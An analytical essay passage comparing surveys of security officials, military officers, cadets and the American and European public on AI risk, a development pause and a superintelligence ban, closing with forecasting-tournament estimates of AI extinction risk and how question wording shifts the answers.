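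Respondents came closer to the campaigners' position when IST asked which kind of AI developers should prioritise. Only 10% chose systems that are both general-purpose and highly autonomous, while 78% chose systems with one of those properties or neither. Supporters of the 2025 statement similarly call for AI tools but not superintelligence. However, respondents could consider a technology a low priority without wanting to prohibit it.

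Reiner and Shanahan take a middle position. They advise frontier AI companies to build the capacity to test and verify their systems instead of putting their resources into the race for capability. Following this advice would probably slow a company down, but would not require it to stop.

According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, a vocal minority of respondents thought that artificial general intelligence was a useless concept for policy, and some of them accused companies of bending its definition to "create hype for investment". Others complained that the government had too few technical experts and relied on the industry to explain its own products. One called the policy community "poorly equipped to separate promotional hype from technical reality".

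If that complaint is correct, the survey is weaker as independent evidence. Officials who learn about AI from the companies that build it may be repeating those companies' forecasts when they say 2032. Their agreement with technologists would then partly be the same opinion counted twice. Relying on the companies could also make officials too relaxed, if company briefings tend to be reassuring. The survey answers don't show which effect is stronger.

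### The Council on Foreign Relations survey

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank and membership organisation, ran a larger survey at nearly the same time. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports 362 responses between 30 April and 16 June 2026, 237 of which covered every section. CFR emailed its individual and corporate members and a network of foreign policy institutes in other countries.

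CFR asked respondents what they expected the world to look like in 2035, not what they wanted. The published results contain no estimate of extinction risk and no question about support for a pause, so they can't show how many foreign policy experts would back one. They do show what many of these experts think of the conditions under which a pause would have to work.

These respondents were probably less connected to the AI field than IST's. Of the 232 who gave their main field, 28% named international relations or security studies, 17% research in AI or computer science, and 13% government or a multilateral organisation. In international relations, 73% rated their expertise four or five out of five, compared with 39% in technical developments in AI. Of those who gave their age, 41% were 65 or over, and 84% were based in North America.

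The 28% who named international relations or security studies, about 65 people, are the closest thing in either survey to a sample of international relations scholars, though some may be practitioners. Brandt and Segal do not report this group's answers separately, so readers cannot tell whether it is more or less hopeful than the computer scientists in the same survey.

Most respondents expected AI to be governed poorly. More than 80% gave a score below 50 on a scale where 100 means all major countries follow and enforce common rules, and the median score was 29. Only 5% thought domestic institutions were keeping pace with AI. A plurality thought a binding multilateral agreement, if one ever came, would most likely start with an agreement between the United States and China, and 53% thought a conflict between the two countries would fragment governance further.

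More than 70% of respondents thought that a binding treaty or a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent, and only 9% expected an accident to have little effect. Brandt and Segal conclude from this, in their summary *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, that respondents see an accident as "the most likely trigger for change". The full results don't support that conclusion, because a person can think an accident would make governance more coherent without thinking it more likely to cause change than a treaty or a change of president.

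In the full results, 44% of the experts thought that large protests against AI would make governance more coherent, and 35% expected little effect. More coherent governance could still mean weak rules. The experts were more doubtful that protests would change who can build frontier AI, with 54% expecting little effect and the rest about evenly divided over whether protests would lead to fewer or more actors being able to build it. The experts were asked about large protests, but rallies so far have drawn hundreds of people at most.

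One of the survey's main disagreements was over how many actors would be able to build frontier AI in 2035. 46% of respondents expected it to stay with two or three, 54% expected it to spread to dozens of states and other groups, and very few gave an answer in the middle. A pause might need the consent of only a couple of governments if the technology stays concentrated, but one agreed today would get harder to enforce every year if it spreads. Among respondents aged 35 to 49, 61% expected it to stay concentrated, compared with 32% of those aged 65 or over, so a younger sample might well have produced the opposite majority.

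43% of respondents thought that a binding treaty would itself keep AI in few hands. Brandt and Segal suggest that they were thinking of Cold War arms control, which limited the number of countries with nuclear weapons and left the existing nuclear powers in place. An AI treaty on that model could protect the companies already at the frontier. Some of PauseAI's critics raise a similar objection about regulatory capture.

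### Officers and cadets

Researchers who survey the armed forces about AI mostly ask whether officers would trust an AI system to do a military job. This trust has little to do with whether officers expect AI to cause a catastrophe. An officer may trust a well-tested program that recognises enemy aircraft and still fear superintelligence. Another may distrust the program because it makes stupid mistakes, and think superintelligence is a fantasy for the same reason.

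In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023, most of them aged 36 to 55. The armed forces will choose future generals and admirals from this group. He used a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies the details of invented cases to measure how much each detail affects people's ratings. Each officer read nine versions of a scenario in which the US Army uses a new AI technology in a large war against an equal opponent. The versions differed in nine respects, including how precise the technology was, how much control humans kept, how many civilians died and who regulated the technology. The officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to run from zero to one.

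Average trust was 0.70 when the technology had the highest precision and 0.59 when it had the lowest, both on the trusting side of the scale. Officers trusted AI more for gathering intelligence than for strikes, and more when humans kept some control. Brookings' *Trust but verify*, Lushenko's account for general readers, presents these results as evidence against the assumption that soldiers trust AI automatically.

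International regulation also raised the officers' trust. This suggests that they don't oppose all outside rules, which should encourage anyone who wants a treaty on military AI. But Lushenko notes that international rules may also spread the blame when something goes wrong, such as when civilians die. Officers who favor rules for that reason want legal cover for using AI and may not want to use it less.

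In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin surveyed 236 of the 529 cadets on a compulsory course at the US Military Academy at West Point for *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from nine countries who were no older than 25 and had been to university. Everyone decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then usually received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer.

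The cadets changed their answers a little more than half as often as the civilians. They were nearly twice as likely to change them when the adviser had been extensively tested as when testing was still going on, but whether the adviser was human made almost no difference. They seem to have been judging the evidence that the adviser gave good advice.

Kahn and colleagues also asked for opinions about AI in general, and the cadets were both more excited and more worried than the civilians. The researchers scored each statement by subtracting the percentage who disagreed from the percentage who agreed. The cadets scored 79.5 for finding AI exciting, compared with 61.6 for the civilians. For worrying about its dangers, the cadets scored 36.2 and the civilians 16.2. Yet the cadets mostly rejected the idea that AI is sinister, while the civilians narrowly accepted it.

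Military training may not be what made the cadets more alert to the dangers of AI. The civilians answered in 2022, three years before the cadets and almost certainly before most of them had heard of ChatGPT. Kahn and colleagues defend the comparison partly on the ground that identifying aircraft requires no knowledge of AI. That is a good defence of the experiment but a weak one of the opinion questions, since three years of news about AI could have made any group more excited and more worried. The cadets were also all at an American academy and mostly men, whereas the civilians came from several countries and were mostly women. Cadets who worry about the dangers of AI may also be thinking only of errors such as a program mistaking an airliner for a bomber.

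None of these studies isolates officers' views on extinction. IST asked about extinction and surveyed some officers, but did not report their answers separately. The subject does come up in military journals. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an essay from the Marine Corps University's press, Zweibelson (2026) expects AI to exceed human abilities within a decade and argues that conventional military thinking cannot contain it. Officers can therefore encounter this argument in their professional reading, but the essay doesn't show how many accept it.

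### China, verification and the bomb

Rivalry with China gives security officials reasons both to want AI restrained and to fear restraint. In IST's survey, 54% of respondents thought that AI would raise the risk of escalation between the US and China, and 7% thought it would lower it. Respondents also ranked the loss of American technological superiority to an adversary's AI among the top three military risks. If AI makes war more likely, both countries should slow down, but neither can safely do so alone if the side with worse AI would lose that war.

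Suppose an official puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% if the United States stays ahead and at 8% if China overtakes it. She thinks even 5% is far too high, but she would still oppose an American pause that China ignored, because by her estimate it would raise the risk. She might support a joint pause if she trusted it to hold. Reasoning like this would explain why so many of IST's respondents found the risk unacceptable while so few strongly preferred safety to speed. It would also mean that many of them might support a treaty, even though they would appear to oppose a pause in any poll that doesn't mention China.

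The respondents disagreed about this in their written comments. Some stressed winning the competition, while others would move resources into arms control even if that reduced capability. The Pentagon has already chosen speed, stating in its January 2026 AI strategy, quoted by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A serving official who disagrees can say so much more easily in a confidential survey than by signing a public statement, which may partly explain why the security figures who signed the 2025 statement had all left government.

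In IST's survey, 61% wanted the United States to pursue arms control for AI-enabled weapons and 10% were opposed. Another 14 people wrote their own answers, most of which supported arms control with conditions. Some of the 14 doubted that anyone could design or enforce such an agreement, and others wanted non-binding norms first. A pause would in some ways be even harder to verify and enforce. Unlike missiles, which inspectors can count, a trained AI model is a file that someone can copy, and the same data centre can train models for weapons or for a translation service.

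Of the 42 people who answered IST's optional section on nuclear weapons, 59% wanted to use AI to help verify treaties. AI may therefore make nuclear arms control easier, even if AI itself is hard to bring under arms control.

IST asked respondents which limits on AI they would propose to prevent escalation or large-scale harm. They hardly disagreed about nuclear weapons themselves.

| Limit on AI | Support |
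|---|---|
| Humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons | 96% |
| AI must not control nuclear command systems autonomously | 89% |
| AI must not start military action that could lead to escalation between states | 70% |
| No autonomous cyber operations | 67% |
| No autonomous escalation of operations | 65% |
| No lethal force without human authorisation | 56% |
| No AI in mass surveillance | 52% |

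Support may decline down the table because the later limits could put a country at a greater disadvantage. A country gives up very little by keeping its nuclear decisions in human hands, even if its rival does not, but it may lose a drone battle if it requires a human to approve every lethal shot and its opponent doesn't. A pause on frontier AI is more like the second case, since most of its benefit depends on what other countries do. The 96% therefore shouldn't be treated as a sign of hidden support for a pause.

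Respondents to the nuclear section mainly feared an accident, such as a false warning from an AI system that leaders have no time to check. Half of them thought the risks of bringing AI into nuclear command outweighed the benefits, and 21% were positive about it. When asked about military AI in general, 62% of all respondents put decisions moving faster than human commanders can follow among their top three concerns.

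All seven limits in the table restrict what people may use AI for, so a company could obey them all and keep training stronger models. Pause advocates want to restrict the training itself. Many officials would say that rules on use are enough, because a dangerous system can do little harm if nobody connects it to anything important. That is true only if people can keep the system contained. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked 42 of IST's cybersecurity respondents whether operators could regain control of an AI system that had exceeded its intended scope in cyberspace. None was highly confident, and about a quarter were not confident or thought it might be impossible.

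## What the general public says

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of American adults thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, 8% thought it was developing too slowly, and about a quarter were content with the pace. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026.

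CBS News and YouGov had polled 2,051 adults a week earlier, between 16 and 18 September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that they generally wanted AI to slow down, but very few thought it should stop completely.

People who say AI is developing too fast may not want anything done about it. Pointer (2026), in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*, writes that 70% of people under 30 think the technology "should be slowed", but AP-NORC asked them only about its speed. Someone may feel that AI changes faster than she can keep up with and still not want the government to interfere. Other pollsters have asked directly whether AI should develop more slowly.

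The public wanted AI to slow down before the incidents of summer 2026, so neither the attack on Hugging Face nor Amodei's essay can have created that wish. In February, 63% of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% thought it was advancing too quickly. As early as 2023, a poll commissioned by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, found that 72% of voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*.

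### Slowing, pausing and stopping

Support for a halt depends heavily on what other options the pollster offers. Three polls from September 2026 asked about a halt in different ways. Quinnipiac University in Connecticut gave Americans four options for what AI companies should do (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The news organisation Politico hired the research firm Public First, which asked 2,064 adults to choose between pausing and continuing. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports the American results. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar (Common Dreams, *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*).

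| Answer | Share | Pollster | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | 64% | AP-NORC | Labow |
| Slow down | 47% | Quinnipiac | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Stop until safety can be evaluated | 30% | Quinnipiac | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Pause development | 48% | Public First for Politico | The Blaze |
| Pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | 68% | Data for Progress | Common Dreams |

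In the Quinnipiac poll, 14% wanted to keep the current pace and 5% wanted to go faster, according to El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Arabic report on the poll. The best recent figure for slowdown support is the 77% who wanted AI companies to slow down or stop.

Politico's poll didn't offer slowing down as an option, so people who wanted that had to choose a pause, choose to continue, or say they didn't know, as 22% of respondents did. If the 30% who chose a pause in Quinnipiac's poll would also have chosen one in Politico's, the other 18 points of Politico's 48% must have come from people who would rather slow down. That is about two-fifths of the 47% who chose slowing down in Quinnipiac's poll. This estimate is rough because the two polls used different samples, but it suggests that 30% is the better figure for how many people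 *prefer* a pause, and 48% for how many would accept one if the alternative were carrying on as before.

It also matters whether the halt has an end. CBS asked about stopping AI altogether and found almost no support, while Quinnipiac asked about stopping "until their safety can be evaluated" and found 30%. The second group can expect development to resume. (Some of them may imagine an evaluation that takes a few weeks, which is far less than most pause advocates have in mind.)

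*Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, a Romanian report from Digi24, describes the choice Politico offered. The argument for a pause was that AI is good enough today, so further development should wait in order to reduce risk, while the argument for continuing was that it would bring significant benefits. Giving a reason for each side was fair, but someone happy with current chatbots could choose the pause without fearing AI, because they might simply see no need for better ones.

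Data for Progress asked about a bill that would halt advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set rules, and would permanently ban superintelligence. Someone who cares only about the ban may accept the pause to get it, and someone who wants the pause but dislikes a permanent ban may oppose the whole bill. The 68% therefore measures support for the combined bill, not for the pause or the ban separately.

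Some of the highest figures for a pause come from polls commissioned by campaign groups. The Future of Life Institute hired Bryson Gillette to survey 2,000 adults in autumn 2025, just over two weeks before it launched its Statement on Superintelligence. The institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that just under two-thirds favoured an immediate pause, well above the 48% in Politico's poll a year later. Nearly three-quarters favoured slow, regulated development.

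That second result is close to Quinnipiac's 77% and to the AI Policy Institute's 72% from 2023. Campaigners and independent pollsters get much the same answer when they ask about slowing down. Their results differ more on a pause, where the sponsor's choice of wording matters more. A campaign group can get a high number without falsifying anything by leaving out the milder option that many people would have preferred.

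### Fear of extinction

In a poll of 2,545 American adults by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The poll ran from 9 to 13 October 2026 and provides the latest good figure for public fear of extinction from AI.

Much larger numbers have appeared in headlines. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* repeats Politico's summary of its own September poll. The 63% consists of 17% who thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% who saw a significant risk and 26% who saw a moderate one. Without the moderate group, the total is 37%, which is close to ABC's figure of one third. Quinnipiac's 73% is higher still because it combines the 38% who were very concerned that future AI systems could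 threaten human survival with those who were somewhat concerned.

None of these polls asked for a probability. A respondent who puts the chance at 5% might reasonably call that a high risk because the outcome is so terrible, or a low one because it probably won't happen. The answers describe how people feel about the risk, so it would be a mistake to convert them into probabilities and compare those with AI researchers' estimates.

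Extinction also came last among the five AI risks for which ABC's report gives figures. Of the respondents, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% of many jobs disappearing, 62% of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, and 54% of greater economic inequality. When Quinnipiac asked people which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents.

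If we can treat the two samples as one, most people who want AI to slow down or stop can't be acting on a fear of extinction. The share of adults who want this is 77%, but only 33% see a high risk of extinction, so at least 44% want a slower pace without seeing such a risk. Concern about jobs explains some of the difference. CBS found that people who expect AI to take jobs are also more pessimistic about it in other ways.

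In 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with ties to effective altruism, asked Americans for the most likely cause of human extinction. About 4% named AI and 42% named nuclear war. Nobody seems to have repeated the question since the incidents of summer 2026, so it is unknown whether AI would now rank higher. ABC's 33% doesn't show this, because its respondents rated only the dangers of AI. Someone who rates the risk from AI as high may rate the risk from nuclear war even higher.

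There is surprisingly little evidence that the incidents frightened people. Quinnipiac asked in both March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, and the answers hardly changed, with 53% expecting more harm in September. Opposition to a new data centre nearby did rise, from 65% to 72%, according to 최's Korean report on the poll, *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"*. But people can dislike data centres for many reasons, including electricity prices, without having heard of Hugging Face.

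### A ban on superintelligence

Polling evidence is weakest on the demand to prohibit superintelligence. The most recent figure is the 68% support for the Sanders and Casar bill, which also includes a pause. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can surpass human cognition and resist human attempts to shut it down. This definition makes a ban easier to support, because few people would want to defend a machine that resists being shut down. A ban might get less support if the definition mentioned only intelligence.

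In September 2023, YouGov surveyed 1,118 Americans about AI regulation for the AI Policy Institute. According to Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?*, 63% of voters said regulation should actively prevent superintelligence. That share is high, but an advocacy group commissioned the poll, and the responses are three years old, from a time when ChatGPT had been out for less than a year.

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute took a different approach in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), which reports that voters of both parties thought companies should build the most powerful systems only if people can shut them down and keep them under control. Signers of the October 2025 statement also wanted a prohibition until a condition was met. It is less clear what the voters would want to happen next. An engineer at a frontier company could agree with them and think her current safety tests already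 meet the condition, while a signer of the statement thinks nobody knows how to meet it.

Voters in the June poll also preferred mandatory safety standards to every alternative the institute offered them. Quinnipiac, which has no campaign to promote, similarly found in September that 86% supported making companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed AI development, while 9% opposed it. This is the most popular policy in any of these polls, but also the one for which people have to give up the least, since they are offered safety, with delay mentioned only as a possible side effect.

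### China and medical breakthroughs

Opponents of a slowdown usually argue that it would let China win the AI race. In the Quinnipiac poll, 69% of Americans said it was important to keep competing with China on AI, and 81% said safety should come before staying ahead in the race to innovate. Since these figures add up to 150%, at least half of respondents must think that competing with China is important but that safety should come first.

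The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports that about 80% of people in an AP-NORC poll called keeping AI under human control an extremely or very important aim for government policy on AI. Nearly as many said this of protecting workers, and slightly fewer than half said it of competing with China. Quinnipiac's figure for China is probably higher because it includes people who thought competing was only somewhat important.

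Large majorities have favored caution even when poll questions gave China as the reason for speed. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, about eight in ten voters chose developing AI carefully, to manage the risks, over developing it rapidly, to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). In five different questions in 2023, the AI Policy Institute tested the argument that it is better for America to build superintelligence than for China to do so, and most respondents rejected it each time.

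"Careful" is an easier word to support than "pause", because hardly anyone would call their own policy careless. Executives who want to build AI as quickly as possible also say they are doing it carefully. The Fox result shows that mentioning China doesn't make voters want to rush AI development, but it doesn't show how many would accept a pause that China ignored.

Most of CBS's respondents thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, yet they wanted development to slow down. These views appear contradictory, but respondents could consistently hold both if they imagined an agreement under which China slows down too, or if they thought America was far enough ahead to slow down and keep its lead. Or they may have answered each question without comparing their answers, as people often do in polls, and nobody pressed them to choose.

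CBS attributes the lack of support for a complete stop to AI partly to this wish to compete and partly to hopes of medical and scientific breakthroughs. This is plausible, but the poll doesn't prove it. To measure the effect of medical benefits, a pollster would have to mention them to a random half of the respondents and ask the other half the same question without them. None of these polls appears to have done that for either medicine or China, so how much either affects support for a pause remains a guess. Comparing polls by different companies can't isolate these effects, because the companies also find respondents differently and offer different options.

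### Other countries

Public First also asked its pause question in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. Support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, while 31% to 40% wanted to continue, according to Irtafax's Ukrainian report *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*. The share who saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity ranged from 55% to 65%. On average, 12% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, compared with 17% in the United States.

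These similarities are evidence against the idea that public demand for a pause is a product of Californian culture. Digi24 reports that in several of the countries, most people thought it acceptable for their own country to fall behind in AI if that meant a safer approach. This is easier to say in Spain than in the United States, because Spain does not lead in AI. Nearly half of those who voted for Trump in 2024 thought America should keep up with other countries even if that meant taking risks.

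Gallup polled a wider group of countries and found that more adults felt positive than negative about AI in 34 of 37, according to *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026). This doesn't contradict Public First's results, because a person can enjoy the AI she has and not want anyone to build a much more powerful version, and Public First worded its question in a way that invited that answer. In the ABC poll, Americans made a related distinction, with 57% saying AI was bad for society but only 49% saying it was bad for them personally.

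Six rich Western countries are a small part of the world, and a global pause would need the consent of other countries, above all China. Gallup's question about feelings doesn't measure whether people elsewhere would support a pause.

### Concern without priority

Few voters treat AI as one of the country's main problems. The Argument, an American magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters polled thought extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top issue.

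That leaves about 2% of voters who both expected extinction and put AI in their top two. They were roughly a third of those who named AI at all, so most voters who named it were concerned about something other than extinction. More than nine in ten of the people who thought AI would probably end humanity were more worried about other things.

However, these answers don't show that people don't care. Respondents could name only two issues, and someone who can't pay her rent may choose prices and housing even if she also cares about human extinction. People may also think they can't do anything about the risk. When the Associated Press asked Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, about AI, he brought up the film *The Terminator* and then said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". His main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

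A less charitable explanation is that many people don't really believe what they told the pollster. Someone who thought a disaster that would kill their children was likely would presumably act on it, or at least mention it when asked what mattered most. The same suspicion applies to AI researchers who put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10% but worry most about fake news. Voters have spent less time thinking about the question than those researchers, perhaps only as long as it took to click an answer.

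The Argument's 6% is a better measure of how much priority the public gives AI than AP-NORC's 80% for keeping AI under human control. AP-NORC's respondents could call every aim on a list very important, whereas The Argument made voters choose between AI and everything else that governments do. The 6% dates from before the summer incidents, though, and may have risen since. A newer poll with the same question would be more useful than another one about whether AI is moving too fast.

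### Party, age, sex and education

Democrats are more worried about AI than Republicans, and the gap may be growing. In YouGov's poll from around 1 June 2026, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's poll from late September, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought so. The gap grew from five points to 22, mostly because the Republican figure was lower.

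Two polls by different companies can't prove a trend, but Trump's position could explain one. In September he rejected calls for a slowdown, and he has called warnings about AI a hoax, so Republicans who had no firm opinion may have followed him. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania had found little partisan division in its 2026 survey, which political scientist Matt Levendusky called striking when Americans disagree by party about almost everything else. CBS also found in mid-September that views of AI did not closely follow party. If the division is new, the AP-NORC poll may have been taken as it began.

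Many Republicans still want restraint. In the Data for Progress poll, 63% of them supported the Sanders and Casar bill, compared with 72% of Democrats. In the Politico poll, 44% of Trump's voters wanted to pause and 40% wanted to continue, a small difference. Among those who voted for his opponent, 58% wanted to pause. The parties differ more on the risk of extinction, which 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans rated as high in the ABC poll.

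Polls first found more caution about AI among older people, then more criticism among younger people. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reports that in May 2025, 91% of baby boomers wanted companies to get AI right even if that slowed progress, compared with 74% of Generation Z and 63% of millennials. In March 2026, an earlier Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found almost no difference in concern between millennials, Generation X and boomers, with about 80% of each at least somewhat concerned. In September, AP-NORC found that 70% of people under 30 thought AI was developing too fast, compared with 60% of those aged 60 or over. In October, ABC found that 65% of people under 30 thought AI was bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 or over.

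These polls asked different questions, so they don't measure the size of the change. But Gallup (2026), which asks the same questions each year with Bentley University, also found that Americans became less favourable towards AI in 2026, especially young adults. Young people have more reason than retired people to worry that AI will leave them without work. Among adults under 30, 80% also oppose a new data centre in their community.

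There is much less polling data on sex and education. Women and Democrats were among the more cautious groups in the Fox News poll, though most men also wanted caution. AP-NORC's summary and ABC's report give no breakdown by sex or education. The Blaze asked Politico for demographic details of Politico's poll but had no reply by deadline. A difference by education would matter because technologists are more likely than most people to have degrees, but it would not show how technical knowledge affects opinion.

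### Supporters who don't campaign

People who agree in a Quinnipiac poll that AI companies should stop until someone has evaluated their systems are not pause advocates unless they also say so publicly, and far fewer people have done that. The United States has roughly 265 million adults, so the 30% who agree represent about 80 million people. The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence has 134,015 signatures worldwide, by the larger of the institute's two totals. Even if every signer were American and agreed with Quinnipiac's wording, fewer than one in 500 of those 80 million people would have signed.

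So many people support a slowdown that neither technologists nor any other occupation can be heavily over-represented among them. If technologists are again 50 of every 1,000 people, Quinnipiac's figures imply that 770 of the 1,000 want AI companies to slow down or stop. Even if all 50 technologists were among those 770, they would make up only 6.5% of the group, a representation ratio of 1.3. The highest possible ratio is 1 divided by the share of the population that holds the view, so it is 3.3 for the 30% who want companies to stop. The ratio of 4.2 among advocates in the earlier invented example would be impossible in either group.

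If technologists are heavily over-represented among the people who sign and campaign, it can't be because only they want AI to slow down. They may think about AI more, understand the argument about extinction better, or know the people who organise the letters. Other people may agree that AI should slow down but not sign or campaign. The critics' complaint could therefore be accurate about the signatories and still give a false idea of who holds the opinion.

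It isn't clear that the public takes its views from the industry. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Some of those leaders have warned about AI for years, but a slowdown was already popular in 2023, when most of them argued against one. Jack Clark of Anthropic said at the time that the AI Policy Institute's results seemed to show a gap between elite and popular opinion. People may want restraint partly because they distrust the technologists who are asking for it.

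Wide support does less to answer Cowen's complaint about constituencies. The 77% must include community bankers and car dealers, but a member of Congress notices the people who write to her, give her money or vote on an issue. If 6% of voters rank AI among their top two issues, she can ignore the other 94% at little political risk, and she may not know which party would gain if she took up the issue. In the October ABC poll, 49% of Americans trusted neither party to handle AI. Levendusky thinks this means that whichever party can persuade the public it has the right approach stands to gain. It also leaves opinion open to persuasion in the other direction, since a president can more easily change a view that people hold without much thought.

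## What remains when different groups answer the same question

AI researchers, security officials and ordinary Americans have all answered questions about the danger from AI, but ranking the groups by how afraid they seem would mean very little. The questions covered different disasters over different periods, and some were based on the assumption that very capable AI would exist.

AI researchers' median in the latest AI Impacts survey was 10%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) also reports a median of 10%, for its expert panel's estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if AI progresses rapidly. Someone who saw only the two numbers could easily conclude that the groups agree.

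The two groups were asked about different events, though. The researchers' figure also covers permanent disempowerment and has no deadline. The institute's experts estimated the chance of an event in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. That would mean over 800 million deaths, but the survivors might rebuild.

The experts also had to assume that by 2030 AI could match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. When they assumed slow progress instead, with AI as only a capable assistant, their median was 2%.

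Suppose one of these experts gives 10% for rapid progress and 2% for slow progress, thinks there is a one-in-four chance of the rapid kind, and ignores everything in between. Her overall estimate is 4%:

(0.25 × 10%) + (0.75 × 2%) = 4%

A newspaper could quote her at 2%, 4% or 10% and be accurate each time, provided it printed the condition.

The samples also differ, since the institute's panel includes economists and policy researchers. The lack of a deadline raises the researchers' figure, and the assumption of rapid progress raises the experts', but nobody has measured either effect well enough to subtract it. The security officials' 33% is even harder to compare because it is for AI operating outside human control, which could happen without killing anyone.

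### Percentages and odds

Asking everyone the same question removes most of these differences, but people's answers still depend on the format they have to use. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, explains how the institute ran its experiment with examples of rare events.

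The institute first asked roughly 900 American college graduates, recruited online, to estimate the risks as percentages. Their median estimate was 2% for human extinction caused by AI by 2100, and 5% for extinction from any cause. It then went back to the same people with the list of examples, which included a newborn baby becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". Their median fell to 1 in 30 million for AI and 1 in 15 million for any cause.

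The AI estimate was therefore 600,000 times lower. Among eight billion people, a 2% chance of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths, and a 1-in-30-million chance to fewer than 300. The same people gave both answers, but someone deciding how much to spend on preventing the disaster would reach opposite conclusions from each.

The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the experiment can't show which change lowered the estimates. A follow-up offers some evidence, because several people chose the lowest probability left on the list after the institute removed the rarest events. Karger says they may be bad at judging small probabilities, or may have been trying to say that the risk is very low. If they meant the latter, then people used both 2% and 1 in 30 million to mean "hardly any chance", and neither number is much use as a measurement.

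Experienced people can have the same trouble. Karger mentions Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who told an interviewer she was optimistic about the risk of AI wiping out humanity and put the chance at about 15%.

By the time of the interview, in September 2024, the institute had not tried the odds format on AI specialists or on superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts). An institute employee guessed in the comments on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* that the format would affect them less, because most of the experts had already formed considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. A commenter accepted this but pointed out that an effect this large could be much smaller among these groups and still matter. If the format lowered experts' answers by a factor of only 1,000, a 3% estimate would become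 0.003%.

The answer format may even change how the groups rank by worry. In percentages, the public's estimate of 2% lies between those of superforecasters and AI specialists. In odds, the public's estimate would be far below those of the other two groups, unless theirs fell as well.

### The persuasion tournament

The superforecasters' and specialists' estimates come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or existential risk in general. They made forecasts alone, then argued in teams and revised their forecasts. The institute paid prizes for the explanations that teammates found most useful.

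It counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people survived. These are the median estimates for 2100:

| Group | Extinction caused by AI | Extinction from any cause |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3% (AI specialists) | 6% (all experts) |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 1% |
| Public (separate survey, in percentages) | 2% | 5% |

AI specialists thought extinction from AI was about eight times as likely as superforecasters did. The public's estimates were much closer to the specialists', and Karger joked that the institute could have asked random people on the internet instead. This similarity gives some reason to doubt that the specialists' figure reflects their expertise.

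Experts and superforecasters disagreed less about catastrophes short of extinction. The experts' median estimate of the chance that at least a tenth of humanity would die within five years, from any cause, was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 9%. The experts' estimate was therefore about twice as high, compared with six times as high for extinction. The superforecasters' median for a catastrophe of that size caused by AI was 2.13%, and the AI specialists' was several times higher.

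The teams' written arguments help explain why extinction divided them more. Many forecasters thought that killing everybody would be extremely hard. They argued that isolated tribes and people in the remotest deserts would take great effort to find and pose no threat to an AI, and that the world's armed forces would fight back. Others answered that an AI could release a new pathogen or build self-replicating machines. Someone convinced by the first argument can still expect AI to kill hundreds of millions of people.

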